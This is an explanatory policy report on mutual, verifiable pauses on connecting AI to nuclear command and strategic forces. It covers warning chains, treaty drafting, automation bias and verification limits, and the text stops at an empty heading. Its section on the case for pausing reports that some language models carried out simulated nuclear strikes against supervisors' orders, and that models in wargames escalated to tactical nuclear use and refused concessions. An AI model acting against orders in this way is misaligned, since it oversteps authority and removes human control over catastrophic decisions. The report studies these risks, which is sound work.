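# Verified mutual pauses on connecting AI to nuclear and other strategic forces

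## Strategic forces, AI and the basics of arms control

In a mutual pause on connecting artificial intelligence (AI) to strategic forces, rival nuclear powers would agree not to add new connections of specified kinds, either for a set period or until they meet an agreed condition. A verified pause would also give each side ways to check that the others are complying. No such pause exists. The idea mainly concerns the United States, Russia and China because they hold the three largest nuclear arsenals.

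Strategic forces are nuclear weapons, the missiles, submarines and bombers that deliver them, and the sensors, networks and commands that direct them. The term also includes conventional systems that can threaten any of these. Coupling means connecting an AI system to strategic forces so that the AI's output can affect warning, planning, decision or execution. The AI could be a narrow pattern-recognition program that sorts radar tracks, or a large language model that drafts a summary for a general.

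### Nuclear command, control and communications

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and systems that warn of attack, support decisions on nuclear use and transmit orders. It must ensure that a weapon always works when the president orders its use and never works otherwise, two demands that are in tension. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study of American NC3 for the Federation of American Scientists, calls the first positive control and the second negative control.

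The American nuclear command network is large, and much of it is old. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, cite an estimate of more than 200 ground, space and airborne systems, most of which also serve conventional missions. Because of this sharing, which specialists call entanglement, an AI tool bought for ordinary military operations may end up feeding information to nuclear ones. Russia inherited a similar network from the Cold War. China's is simpler, and Saltini and colleagues think China can add new technology faster because it has less old hardware to work around.

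### One warning, from sensor to launch crew

The steps below follow the American sequence, because its outline is public. Hays puts the warning time for an intercontinental attack at as little as 15 to 30 minutes. Submarine-launched, regional or hypersonic missiles may leave only minutes. All the steps must fit within this time, so a longer step leaves less time for the others. Hays does not divide the time between them, and the split would vary with the attack.

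Infrared satellites would probably detect a missile attack first, from the heat of the rocket plumes. Large radars in Alaska, Greenland and England, which cover the polar routes, would then pick up the missiles. The United States wants two independent kinds of sensor to detect an attack before it raises an alert, a rule called dual phenomenology. Reflected sunlight can look like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but it will not produce a matching radar track.

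Warning satellites already recognised missile plumes automatically in the 1970s, and the hope is that machine learning will do the same job with fewer mistakes. Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. It also describes proposed uses, such as comparing a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or detecting a sensor that has begun to fail. Detecting failing sensors may be the more valuable use, because technical faults have caused several past nuclear false alarms. However, a model that merges satellite and radar data before any person sees either could undo the two-sensor rule, since a single error in the model would then look like agreement between sensors. Hays also worries that the speed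 of automation may lead operators to bypass the sensors they need for corroboration.

The data then go to command centres such as the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon, where officers judge whether an attack is under way through a series of scripted conferences over secure lines. The early conferences are for assessing the warning. If the evidence of an attack grows stronger, a missile attack conference follows to coordinate the response, and then a final conference to oversee the sending of orders. In 1979 a training tape set off a false warning at NORAD, the North American air defence command, but the process did not reach a missile attack conference.

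Fusing and summarising data are the obvious jobs for AI at this stage. Much of the fusion is already automatic. Saltini and colleagues list threat-assessment algorithms in the existing US attack-warning system. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, wants much more automation. In *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a call for proposals that closed on 24 September 2026, DIU sought software to combine live video, satellite imagery, radar and classified intelligence reports, and to show the result within five seconds of the data's arrival, ideally two. The output would go to human operators and, machine to machine, into automated command workflows. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presented the project as a tool for missile defence. Its use in nuclear warning is an inference, but a plausible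 one because many systems serve both missions.

Whether faster assessment would make anyone safer depends on how people use the time saved. Hays allows that clearer data could leave time for longer conferences with more decision-makers. It could equally lead them to act sooner on a machine's judgment. Agahi points out that detecting a launch is easier than deciding whether it is a genuine threat, which takes political and military context that the software may lack.

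In the United States, only the president can order nuclear use. A military aide stays nearby with a briefcase of war plans and communications equipment, and the president proves his identity with codes from a card. He can choose a prepared strike option or ask Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters in charge of US nuclear forces, for one tailored to the crisis. Trevithick (2025) writes in *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* that the president would have tens of minutes at best to decide, and possibly far less. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, links decision times of only minutes to cases such as launch on warning, in which a state fires before the incoming missiles land. In other crises, leaders may have days or weeks. The United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would launch on warning, after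 the first detonations or only after the whole attack has ended.

Software at this step would be decision support, which sorts, summarises or recommends but does not issue orders. General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, said in November 2024 that he would like to come back to the president with options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. He thought AI could help by processing intelligence and tracking the state of his forces. Hays describes a more ambitious version, close to a wargame in near real time, that would model how an adversary might respond to each American move. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to be used in targeting as well, regenerating and re-ranking strike options as new intelligence arrives. They infer this from STRATCOM's priorities and from the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which lists "adaptive nuclear planning" among the functions of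 NC3.

Once the president decides, the Pentagon command centre and STRATCOM turn the order into an emergency action message, a short encrypted code. They send it over several channels at once, including satellite links and the very-low-frequency radio that reaches submerged submarines. Software already composes these messages after a human has made the decision. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command wants AI to choose the route too. At a March 2025 panel covered by Trevithick, he said that no human operator could work out which of the many paths was fastest and which an enemy had compromised. Hays places AI routing in his middle category of risk, because automatic rerouting could accidentally cut a key decision-maker out of the network.

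Launch crews check the message against sealed codes they received in advance, and two people must act independently before a launch can go ahead. Electronic locks, called permissive action links, keep most US weapons from arming without an authorised command. Bombers can turn back after take-off, but nobody can disable a land-based missile once it has left the silo. AI has little to do here beyond checking that commands are authentic and watching for anomalies. Even these uses have a drawback, because the designers of the locks, Hays notes, added friction on purpose to give people a last chance to notice a mistake. He reserves his highest risk category for uses such as AI carrying out a strike without human authorisation. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, on the same panel as Neuman, said that the president would always make the decision.

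### What the three powers have adopted

American officials have been fairly open about how they intend to use AI. Cotton told the Senate in March 2025 that STRATCOM would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", and he spoke of a path toward adopting it in the nuclear systems architecture. He also promised a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and executing a presidential decision. Congress had already included a statement of policy in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, told the command's 2026 symposium that the Pentagon was modernising NC3 and integrating AI and autonomous systems, as Salem reported in *STRATCOM*. Correll listed these separately, so his remark does not establish that the AI is going into NC3.

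Experts disagree about whether AI has moved from plans into fielded systems. Saltini and colleagues judge it "highly likely" that the integration of cutting-edge AI is already underway. Part of their evidence is that OpenAI has given researchers at the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories access to its reasoning models, and that Anthropic has worked with the Department of Energy to evaluate one of its Claude models in the nuclear domain. This is weak support, because those laboratories design and maintain warheads and do not run the warning network or carry the president's orders. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, wrote a few months later that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to put AI directly into NC3. That is hard to reconcile with Cotton's testimony unless "directly" has a very narrow meaning. Hays comes closest to resolving the conflict, writing that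 STRATCOM is exploring AI but that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put it into the critical decision nodes of NC3.

The public American record shows conventional automation at nearly every step, machine learning in development for warning, and declared plans to use AI for decision support and message routing. It shows no plan to let AI authorise or launch a strike.

The claims about Russia and China, by contrast, don't establish what either country has actually installed. Hays offers a forecast, advising American planners to assume that both will build increasingly sophisticated AI into their NC3. Saltini and colleagues deduce from the shape of China's network that it could modernise quickly. Uncertainty about what is installed can itself do harm, since, as Shanahan argues, the mere perception that a rival is handing parts of its nuclear command to AI could be destabilising.

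### Second-strike capability and the conventional uses of AI

A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with damage the attacker would find unacceptable. Much of deterrence theory depends on this capability. If both sides can retaliate after any attack, neither gains by striking first, and neither has to react to an ambiguous warning within minutes. This assurance comes mostly from forces an enemy cannot find, chiefly submarines at sea and mobile missile launchers on land.

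AI could weaken a state's ability to retaliate without being connected to nuclear command systems, by improving an enemy's tracking and missile defences. The number of warheads a state can expect to land in retaliation is the number it starts with, multiplied by the share that survives the first attack and the share of survivors that gets through the enemy's defences. In an invented example, a state has 100 single-warhead missiles, of which 30% would survive and 90% of those would get through, so it can expect 27 warheads to land. If better tracking halves the survival rate to 15% and better interceptors cut the share getting through to 60%, it can expect only 9. Planners worry about sensors and defences together because their effects multiply.

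A state in that position has bad choices. It can build more missiles, scatter them at the first sign of trouble, or prepare to launch them on warning of an attack, before they can be destroyed. Its rival may begin to think a first strike could work. In a crisis, each side knows the other is reasoning this way, which gives both a motive to strike first. Even if the tracking is imperfect, these pressures arise once one side loses confidence that its forces would survive.

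AI could change the survival rate through better tracking. Shanahan singles out AI that could reliably locate submerged submarines or mobile launchers as especially destabilising, but he describes this as a scenario and names no system that can do it. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, add that AI may improve the guidance of long-range conventional missiles, so that a state could attack the launchers it finds without using nuclear weapons. Armed forces already use AI to find ordinary targets. Agahi reports that the US military did so in the 2026 war against Iran and greatly shortened the time that targeting took. Mobile launchers are harder to find because their crews move and hide them, and submarines are harder still.

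Missile defence aims to reduce the share of missiles that get through. Space Systems Command, the acquisition arm of the US Space Force, awarded 20 agreements to 12 companies in late 2025 and early 2026 for interceptors in low orbit, with a demonstration due by 2028. The command says missile defences, space-based tracking and interceptors must work with AI to cope with faster and more manoeuvrable threats. The stated purpose is to protect the American homeland, but a Russian or Chinese planner would have to consider how well the same interceptors would perform against a few surviving missiles fired in retaliation.

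### The vocabulary of arms control

In arms control, rivals limit the number, type, placement or use of weapons through agreements or reciprocal restraint. They do not have to trust each other or disarm.

Verification means collecting evidence about compliance and judging whether that evidence is good enough. No method catches every violation, so how much evidence is enough is a political judgment.

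National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence, which it uses to monitor another state without entering its territory. In an on-site inspection, one party's inspectors visit the other's bases or factories under agreed rules. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic arms, allowed these inspections, but they stopped in March 2020 and had not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026.

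A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline or advance notice of a missile test, that reduces misunderstanding without limiting forces.

The United States, Britain and France committed in 2022 to human control over nuclear use, and Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle in November 2024, as Su and colleagues recount. No public agreement limits AI in nuclear forces in a way that lets one power verify another's compliance. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) still describes human launch authority as "a broad political principle" that needs operational safeguards.

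## What a pause would forbid, and the case for and against one

Unlike a promise of human control, a pause cannot be vague, because each side would need to know which software it may still install and what would count as a breach by the other. Whether a pause is worthwhile also depends on these details, since a ban on machines ordering a launch and a ban on AI in radar processing would remove different dangers and have different drawbacks.

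### Choices for the drafter

A pause might cover only the launch order, or everything from warning satellites to maintenance schedules. Thirty specialists at a February 2025 workshop in Washington, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), saw little risk in using AI for maintenance and logistics, and much more in using it for planning, targeting and decision support. The term "NC3" would itself be risky in a treaty, because the two countries define it differently. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, note that in China it refers mainly to software for command and control, while the American definition includes the infrastructure for situational awareness, planning and directing forces. Read literally, a clause using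 the term could cover American warning satellites but not Chinese ones.

The text also has to separate AI from decades of older automation. The Washington group used a common American definition of AI as a computer's ability to do tasks that have traditionally required human intelligence. That would cover the rule-based programs that already combine early-warning data in the US network. A drafter could instead ban only machine learning, in which a program derives its settings from examples rather than from rules written by programmers. Most old equipment would then fall outside the ban, but so would a badly written set of rules doing the same job. The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025) lists this unclear boundary among the reasons the five permanent members of the UN Security Council may struggle to agree. A drafter could also define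 the ban by function, whatever the technique, and cover, for example, any software that labels an object as a missile. That would be clearer, but it would also stop ordinary engineering work.

A pause on new connections between AI and strategic forces leaves existing systems in place. This makes it easier to sign, since nobody has to dismantle anything. But it also favors whichever side has installed more, and gives both sides a reason to rush half-tested software into service before the start date.

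Updates are harder to deal with. Suppose the baseline includes an AI program that classifies missile plumes, and its operators retrain it to recognise a new missile. Its function is the same, but its settings have changed, so it may also behave differently on other objects. If retraining counts as new coupling, the classifier will become outdated as missiles change. If it doesn't, a party can replace the model piece by piece until none of the original is left. A compromise would allow repairs and retraining but forbid new functions and new recipients for the output, though the other side may not be able to tell the difference. The drafter must also decide whether to allow laboratory work and exercises, since these could let each side finish its systems and keep them ready to connect.

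### Three possible scopes

The narrowest pause would bar AI from ordering or carrying out a nuclear launch without a human decision. It would remove the risk that a software fault, or an intruder in the network, fires weapons directly. Although governments already say that humans should decide, accepting this pause could mean giving up a military advantage. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, says their earlier experiments found that automated threats may be more credible precisely because humans have less control over them. According to a familiar argument in deterrence theory, an attacker might doubt that leaders whose country has already suffered a nuclear attack would order retaliation, because they may gain nothing by killing millions in return. An automatic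 system would fire anyway, so a state that worries about losing its leaders in a first strike has some reason to want one.

A ban on giving AI launch authority would still allow it in nearly everything that happens before the order. The American statement of policy for fiscal year 2025 has the same gap. As quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, it protects the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". If a president ordered a launch because of a false warning and a crew turned its keys by hand, the launch would satisfy that wording.

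A pause on new AI in warning and decision support would reach those earlier steps. It would keep out a model's confident false statements and any flaws an enemy has planted in its training data. Older equipment would still produce false alarms, and the pause would also keep out any AI that might catch them. The boundary is also blurred, because nuclear and conventional systems are entangled. Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's plan to link the sensors and commanders of all its services, has five lines of effort. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that one of them is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

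The third option would forbid new AI for finding an opponent's nuclear forces, in order to protect second-strike capability and so reduce the pressure to fire early. In the earlier invented example, better tracking and better interceptors together cut a retaliation from 27 warheads to 9. A tracking pause would keep the survival rate at 30%, but interceptors would still improve, leaving an expected retaliation of 18 warheads. Tracking could also improve without AI, through more satellites or new kinds of sensor. According to the Future of Life Institute's brief, a tracking pause matters most to China, which relies on mobile launchers that American forces must not be able to find. It would be a large sacrifice for the United States, because software that finds a missile launcher on a road is much the same as software that finds any other military truck. A tracking pause would not address errors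 in a state's own warning system.

### Why a human in the loop may not be enough

Officials who promise human control often mean a human in the loop, who must approve an action before it happens. A human on the loop only watches, but can intervene. Su and colleagues find that states have not defined which actions must stay under human oversight, and each state may have a different arrangement in mind.

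Even a person with full authority can end up approving whatever the machine recommends. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output. An operator may fail to act because the system raised no alarm, or may act on bad advice because the system gave it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites earlier research which found that people make more of these errors with automation that is constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. This is a problem for missile warning, because officers who have seen a system be right for years have little reason to keep checking it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting took extra work.

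Training may reduce automation bias. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify targets, then gave them advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answers. The cadets showed less automation bias than a comparison group of 702 members of the public in nine countries. They were also less prone to algorithm aversion, the opposite error, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Algorithm aversion can also be deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board, although, by Kahn and colleagues' account, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. The cadet result is encouraging but limited, because a survey that took a median of 12 minutes is a poor stand-in for a missile warning.

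Faster analysis gives leaders more time to think if only their side has it. But if both sides optimise for speed, the Future of Life Institute argues in its brief, that advantage disappears and leaders leave more of the decision to machines.

Some outputs are also impossible to check in the time available. If a program reports that missiles have left a particular field, radar should confirm it within minutes, but no sensor can confirm a prediction that the adversary will back down after a limited strike. The officer can accept or reject a recommendation based on that prediction but cannot verify it. There have been few nuclear crises to learn from, and Su and colleagues say this lack of data pushes developers towards large language models, whose advice under pressure is itself in doubt.

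Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, would treat the human as one safeguard among several, with a failure rate like the others. They borrow a method from reactor safety called an event tree, which multiplies the probabilities that each safeguard fails. Here is a version with invented numbers. False threat data appears once in ten years, redundant systems miss it one time in 100, operators miss it one time in 100, and leaders then act on it one time in 1,000:

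0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 1 in 100 million per year

Saltini and Pan suggest 1 accidental launch in 10 million years as an example of a ceiling, and the risk from this configuration is well below that. But if automation bias makes the operators miss the error half the time, the risk rises to 1 launch in 2 million years, even with a human still in the loop. That is five times the ceiling.

### One sentence, five systems

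A first attempt at a ban might read: "For five years, no party shall connect a new AI system to its nuclear forces if the system could influence a decision to use nuclear weapons." This wording fails in a different way for each of five systems, even though it sounds strict.

Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, is a Soviet system that went on duty in 1985 to guarantee retaliation even if a first strike killed the leadership. According to former Soviet officers, leaders switch it on in a crisis. If it then detects nuclear explosions and loses contact with the General Staff, authority passes to a small crew in a deep bunker, who can launch rockets that broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. The ban would not cover Perimeter, though few systems come closer to the popular fear of a machine starting a nuclear war, because it isn't new and public accounts describe fixed rules, not machine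 learning. Deleting the word "new" would bring in old systems, but Russia would then have to alter or explain one of its most secret ones.

The ban covers a new AI classifier that tells missile plumes from reflected sunlight. That may be a mistake, because such a tool could prevent false alarms. The ban would also be easy to get around. If an older program already did the job, the owner can call the classifier an update. If the satellite belongs to a missile-defence programme, the owner can say that nothing new has entered the nuclear forces, even though nuclear commanders see the same data.

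The word "connect" is ambiguous when applied to a language model that summarises intelligence. An analyst might run the model on an ordinary office network and carry its summary into the briefing on paper. A ban on technical connections alone would not cover this, but one that also counted text that people carry would cover much of the office software in a modern defence ministry.

The owner of a targeting planner, which ranks strike options, could argue that it affects how to use nuclear weapons but not whether to use them. A planner for conventional missile strikes on an enemy's nuclear launchers has no link to its owner's nuclear forces, though it may frighten the rival more than anything else on this list.

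Poseidon is a Russian nuclear-powered torpedo that carries a nuclear warhead and steers itself over very long distances. President Putin unveiled it in 2018 and in October 2025 announced a test under reactor power. The ban would not apply to its steering software, which runs after a human has decided to launch and so cannot influence that decision. However, the voyage could last days, and the war might end before the torpedo arrived. Public sources do not establish whether its operators could recall it.

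The scopes described earlier would divide the five systems like this:

| System | No AI launch authority | No new AI in warning and decision support | No new AI for finding nuclear forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter | Only if the pause includes old, rule-based systems | Only if the pause includes old, rule-based systems | No |
| Missile-warning classifier | No | Yes | No |
| Intelligence summariser | No | Yes, if the text counts output that people carry by hand | Only if it helps locate launchers |
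| Targeting planner | No | Yes, for nuclear options | Yes, if it tracks launchers |
| Poseidon | Unclear, since people launch it and software steers it | No | No |

A better text would list the functions it covers instead of saying "AI", and would apply based on who receives the output instead of which systems are connected. It would also need a separate clause for weapons that steer themselves after launch. Each of these changes would make the ban longer and add wording that could be disputed.

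### The case for pausing

Nuclear warning systems have failed before. Besides the 1979 training tape incident, a faulty computer chip made American displays show nonexistent missiles in June 1980. In September 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated satellite system, Oko, reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. In 1995 Russian operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack, and officers activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase.

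These cases support a pause even though none involved machine learning, because in each one people had time and reason to doubt the warning. Petrov later explained that a real first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles. If a program had merged his satellite data with all the other data and shown him a single high probability of attack, he would have had less reason to be suspicious.

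AI could also fail in ways that nobody has tested. Engineers can try a plume detector on recordings of many real launches, but they have no comparable record for testing an AI that gives advice in nuclear crises. The workshop's participants knew of no American process or metrics for judging proposals to put more AI into NC3. A pause would give time to develop them.

Experiments with language models offer more direct evidence. Fujimoto and Benz summarise a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which some of the 12 models tested carried out simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisors' orders, and better reasoning did not remove the problem. Payne had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear states in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.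 At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model chose any of the eight concessions available. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. This is troubling because a real warning allows little time to respond. However, the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully isolate their effect.

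Three games reached all-out war. In two of them, the model had chosen a lower step of escalation, but a rule simulating accidents raised its choice to all-out war. This makes the models look less reckless, though accidents also happen in real crises.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a much simpler set-up and got less escalatory answers. It gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, and chose to use them in under 2%.

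The gap between 95% and 2% is smaller than it looks because Payne counted whole games, each with about 31 choices. If every choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half the games would include nuclear use. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in study design. Payne's models were in an ongoing contest that one side would win, while Jensen and colleagues asked for single recommendations.

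Jensen and colleagues' finding on consistency may matter more for decision support. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A commander who asked once would not know that a second try might give a different answer.

Neither study shows how an officer would use such advice, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. Developers have since released stronger models. The results are a good reason to keep language models from recommending strikes until someone has tested the systems with the staff who would use them, but they don't apply to a classifier that distinguishes rocket plumes from sunlight.

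Timing also favours a pause, because restraint is easier before commanders have come to depend on a system. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work continues on uses such as cybersecurity for NC3. The Washington workshop found that much of the American network is too old to run modern AI.

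### The case against

The most serious objection is that a pause could block technology that makes nuclear war less likely. The Federation of American Scientists' memo gives early warning as its example of a stabilising use, since AI could process more satellite and radar data and give leaders more time to decide. The false alarms of 1979 to 1995 also support this objection, because they came from the kind of equipment a pause would preserve. Supporters of a pause can answer that leaders can gain time in other ways. For instance, a state that does not plan to launch on warning does not need to decide before the missiles land.

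Some states worry less about false alarms than about false negatives, meaning real attacks that their sensors miss. Su and colleagues say that fear of missing a fast, stealthy strike, even a conventional one, can drive states to adopt AI sooner. Such a state would see a pause as an order to keep relying on warning systems that might miss an attack.

A pause would also preserve existing inequalities, and the United States and China could each reasonably think it was getting the worse deal. The United States would keep its larger warning network but give up the chance to apply its lead in AI. China, whose simpler network may be easier to modernise, would have to stop before it caught up.

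Saltini and Pan object to fixed prohibitions in general. They argue that a rule naming certain technologies will fall behind as those technologies change, and that it can create a false sense of security while nobody measures the real probability of an accident. They would rather have the United States and China agree on a maximum risk and let each decide how to stay below it. But that approach requires estimates of the risk. The result of the event tree above depended on how often operators miss an error, and nobody knows that figure for a nuclear crisis. Saltini and Pan accept that confident estimates may prove impossible. A temporary ban could be a sensible rule while researchers find out whether such estimates can be made.

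Overall, the arguments favour a pause on language models that assess intentions or recommend strikes, because the experiments are worrying and nobody can check the output in time. The case for a pause is weakest for narrow warning classifiers, which engineers can test and could prevent repeats of some past mistakes. The case for pausing tracking software depends less on whether the AI is reliable, because such software is most threatening when it works perfectly.

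### How long, and what ends it

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) examines how a pause might end. It concerns a cap on the computing power developers may use to train AI in general, not AI in nuclear forces, so only part of its analysis applies here.

Finke rates possible conditions for ending a pause by whether they track the danger, whether the parties can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve, and whether they have worked before. A fixed time limit is easy to verify and has good precedent, but it ends the pause whether or not the danger has decreased. A condition that requires progress on safety tracks the danger better, but it is harder to verify and has little precedent. None of the treaties Finke surveyed includes criteria for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose.

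The recommended agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on these conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it lapse. A party could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

The five-year structure suits a pause on coupling fairly well. The parties could use the time to agree on how to test a warning classifier and how often it may fail, then allow classifiers again before allowing any system that recommends a strike. Some of the other conditions fit badly. Finke considers an absence of AI incidents easy to verify, but states keep their nuclear false alarms secret, so neither side could trust the other's count. The four-month notice period is based on the fastest known construction of a large data centre. A state could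 connect finished software much faster, so the notice period for a coupling pause would have to reflect how long the other side needs to respond.

A pause on coupling would also end more abruptly than a cap on training, which slows AI itself. During the pause, AI would keep improving outside the nuclear forces. If the parties let the pause lapse, each could immediately connect its nuclear forces to AI that had improved for five years, without knowing what the other was about to connect.

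## Why AI in nuclear command is hard to observe, and what inspection gives away

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union counted each other's missile silos by satellite. A pause on connecting AI to strategic forces would be harder to check because little of the AI would be visible from outside. Inspectors who went inside would also see how the host's nuclear command works and where it is weak.

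### A missile silo and a software model

| | Missile silo | Software model in a command centre |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A hardened shaft deep enough to hold a missile | A file. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive |
| Outward signs | Excavation, a heavy door, fences and roads | None that set it apart from other software on the same computers |
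| Number of copies | Each silo is a separate structure in a fixed place | Any number, at almost no cost |
| Time to change | Months or years to build | Minutes to install, though testing and approval may take far longer |
| Civilian twins | Space rockets, which now look different and use different launch sites | The same model may draft office memos or sort commercial satellite images |

Software is easy to copy, which affects what a treaty can usefully limit. If each side may keep 400 silos, one hidden silo makes little difference, but a single copy of a program provides the whole capability, so inspectors would have to establish whether any copy exists. *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* (Rakotoarimanga, 2026) points out that an update can also change what a command system does without visibly changing the hardware.

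Even with a copy of the software, an inspector might not be able to tell how an AI system would behave in a crisis. Fujimoto and Benz note that nuclear verification relied on physical measurements, which trained experts could check against objective standards. No comparable measurement exists for AI behavior. Researchers are trying to reverse-engineer neural networks into parts that people can understand, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

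### What a rival could see from outside

Satellites can find a new data centre by its size, power lines and cooling equipment, and can spot new antennas or construction at a command post. But they cannot show which programs run inside. Running a finished model also takes much less computing power than training it, so a missile-warning classifier might run on a server that was already in the building.

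Signals intelligence, which intercepts communications and other electronic emissions, could reveal more. An agency might overhear contractors discussing the installation of an AI system, or notice that data from a radar had begun flowing to a new address, though encryption would hide the content of most of this traffic. Analysts could also time how quickly a rival's commanders react to simulated attacks during exercises. A drop from ten minutes to two could come from AI, but also from better radios or more practice.

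Breaking into the network and copying the software would reveal the most, but it would be dangerous. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* warns that where conventional and nuclear command systems are integrated, a state could take a cyberattack on the conventional side as a threat to its nuclear arsenal. An intruder who only wanted to check for AI would look much like one preparing to disable the network.

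### Distinguishability and integration

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use two variables to explain why some technologies are easier to control than others. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on physical appearance, on how similarly the military and civilian versions are developed and deployed, and on how fast a state can convert one into the other. A rival needs more information to detect cheating when distinguishability is low. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When integration is high, an inspector who comes to look at one thing learns about many others.

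Civilian nuclear technology is hard to distinguish from military, since the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. But it is a niche technology, so inspectors at a reactor learn little about the host's army, and states have accepted intrusive inspections. In the 1970s, civilian and military space technology also became hard to tell apart, since a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Unlike nuclear technology, satellites were by then widely used by conventional forces and businesses. American and Soviet negotiators tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons.

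Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 weapons technologies, which they divided into 29 episodes because some changed over time. In five episodes, the technology was both hard to distinguish and highly integrated, a combination they call the dead zone. These five produced only one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. Another six episodes involved technologies that were hard to distinguish but niche, and three of those six produced agreements.

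The data cover weapons and the platforms that carry them, but not communications or other supporting technologies, so most AI in NC3 would fall outside the study. Vaynman and Volpe discuss AI only in their conclusion, where they predict that all military AI will fall in the dead zone. That prediction is too broad to apply to a pause, because the three possible scopes differ.

AI systems with launch authority are hard to distinguish from those without it, since the power to send an order may depend on one software setting. Integration is low, however, because few systems carry launch orders and they have no civilian use. Under Vaynman and Volpe's scheme, this combination resembles uranium enrichment, where detection is difficult but states can tolerate inspectors. The scheme is too optimistic here because, although low integration limits what an inspector learns about other forces, the launch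 network is itself among a state's most valuable secrets.

New AI in warning and decision support belongs in the dead zone because American nuclear and conventional systems are closely entangled. The shift from analogue to digital equipment that Hays describes will remove a physical barrier to adding AI. Even so, a classifier on a computer used only for nuclear warning would be less integrated than a language model that serves a whole defence ministry.

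AI for finding nuclear forces is the hardest case. Such software has other military uses and resembles the programs that private companies use to analyse satellite images. To check a ban, inspectors would need access to much of a state's military intelligence. Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting observable behaviour when a technology falls in the dead zone. For example, rivals could agree on how close their anti-submarine forces may come to each other's missile submarines. But a state could detect a violation only after it happened, perhaps too late to prevent the damage.

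Similar technologies can become easier to tell apart, as rockets did. In 1962 American intelligence reported that the Soviet space and missile programmes shared boosters and launch sites. By 1971 analysts could easily tell the two apart, because the missiles had moved into silos and the space rockets had grown larger. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports Hickey's argument that it is crucial to make permitted and restricted AI systems technically easier to tell apart. This could work for launch controls, if a state built them from hardware too simple to run a neural network. It's hard to see how it would work for tracking software, since armed forces want one program that finds every kind of target.

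### Why openness can be worse than no deal

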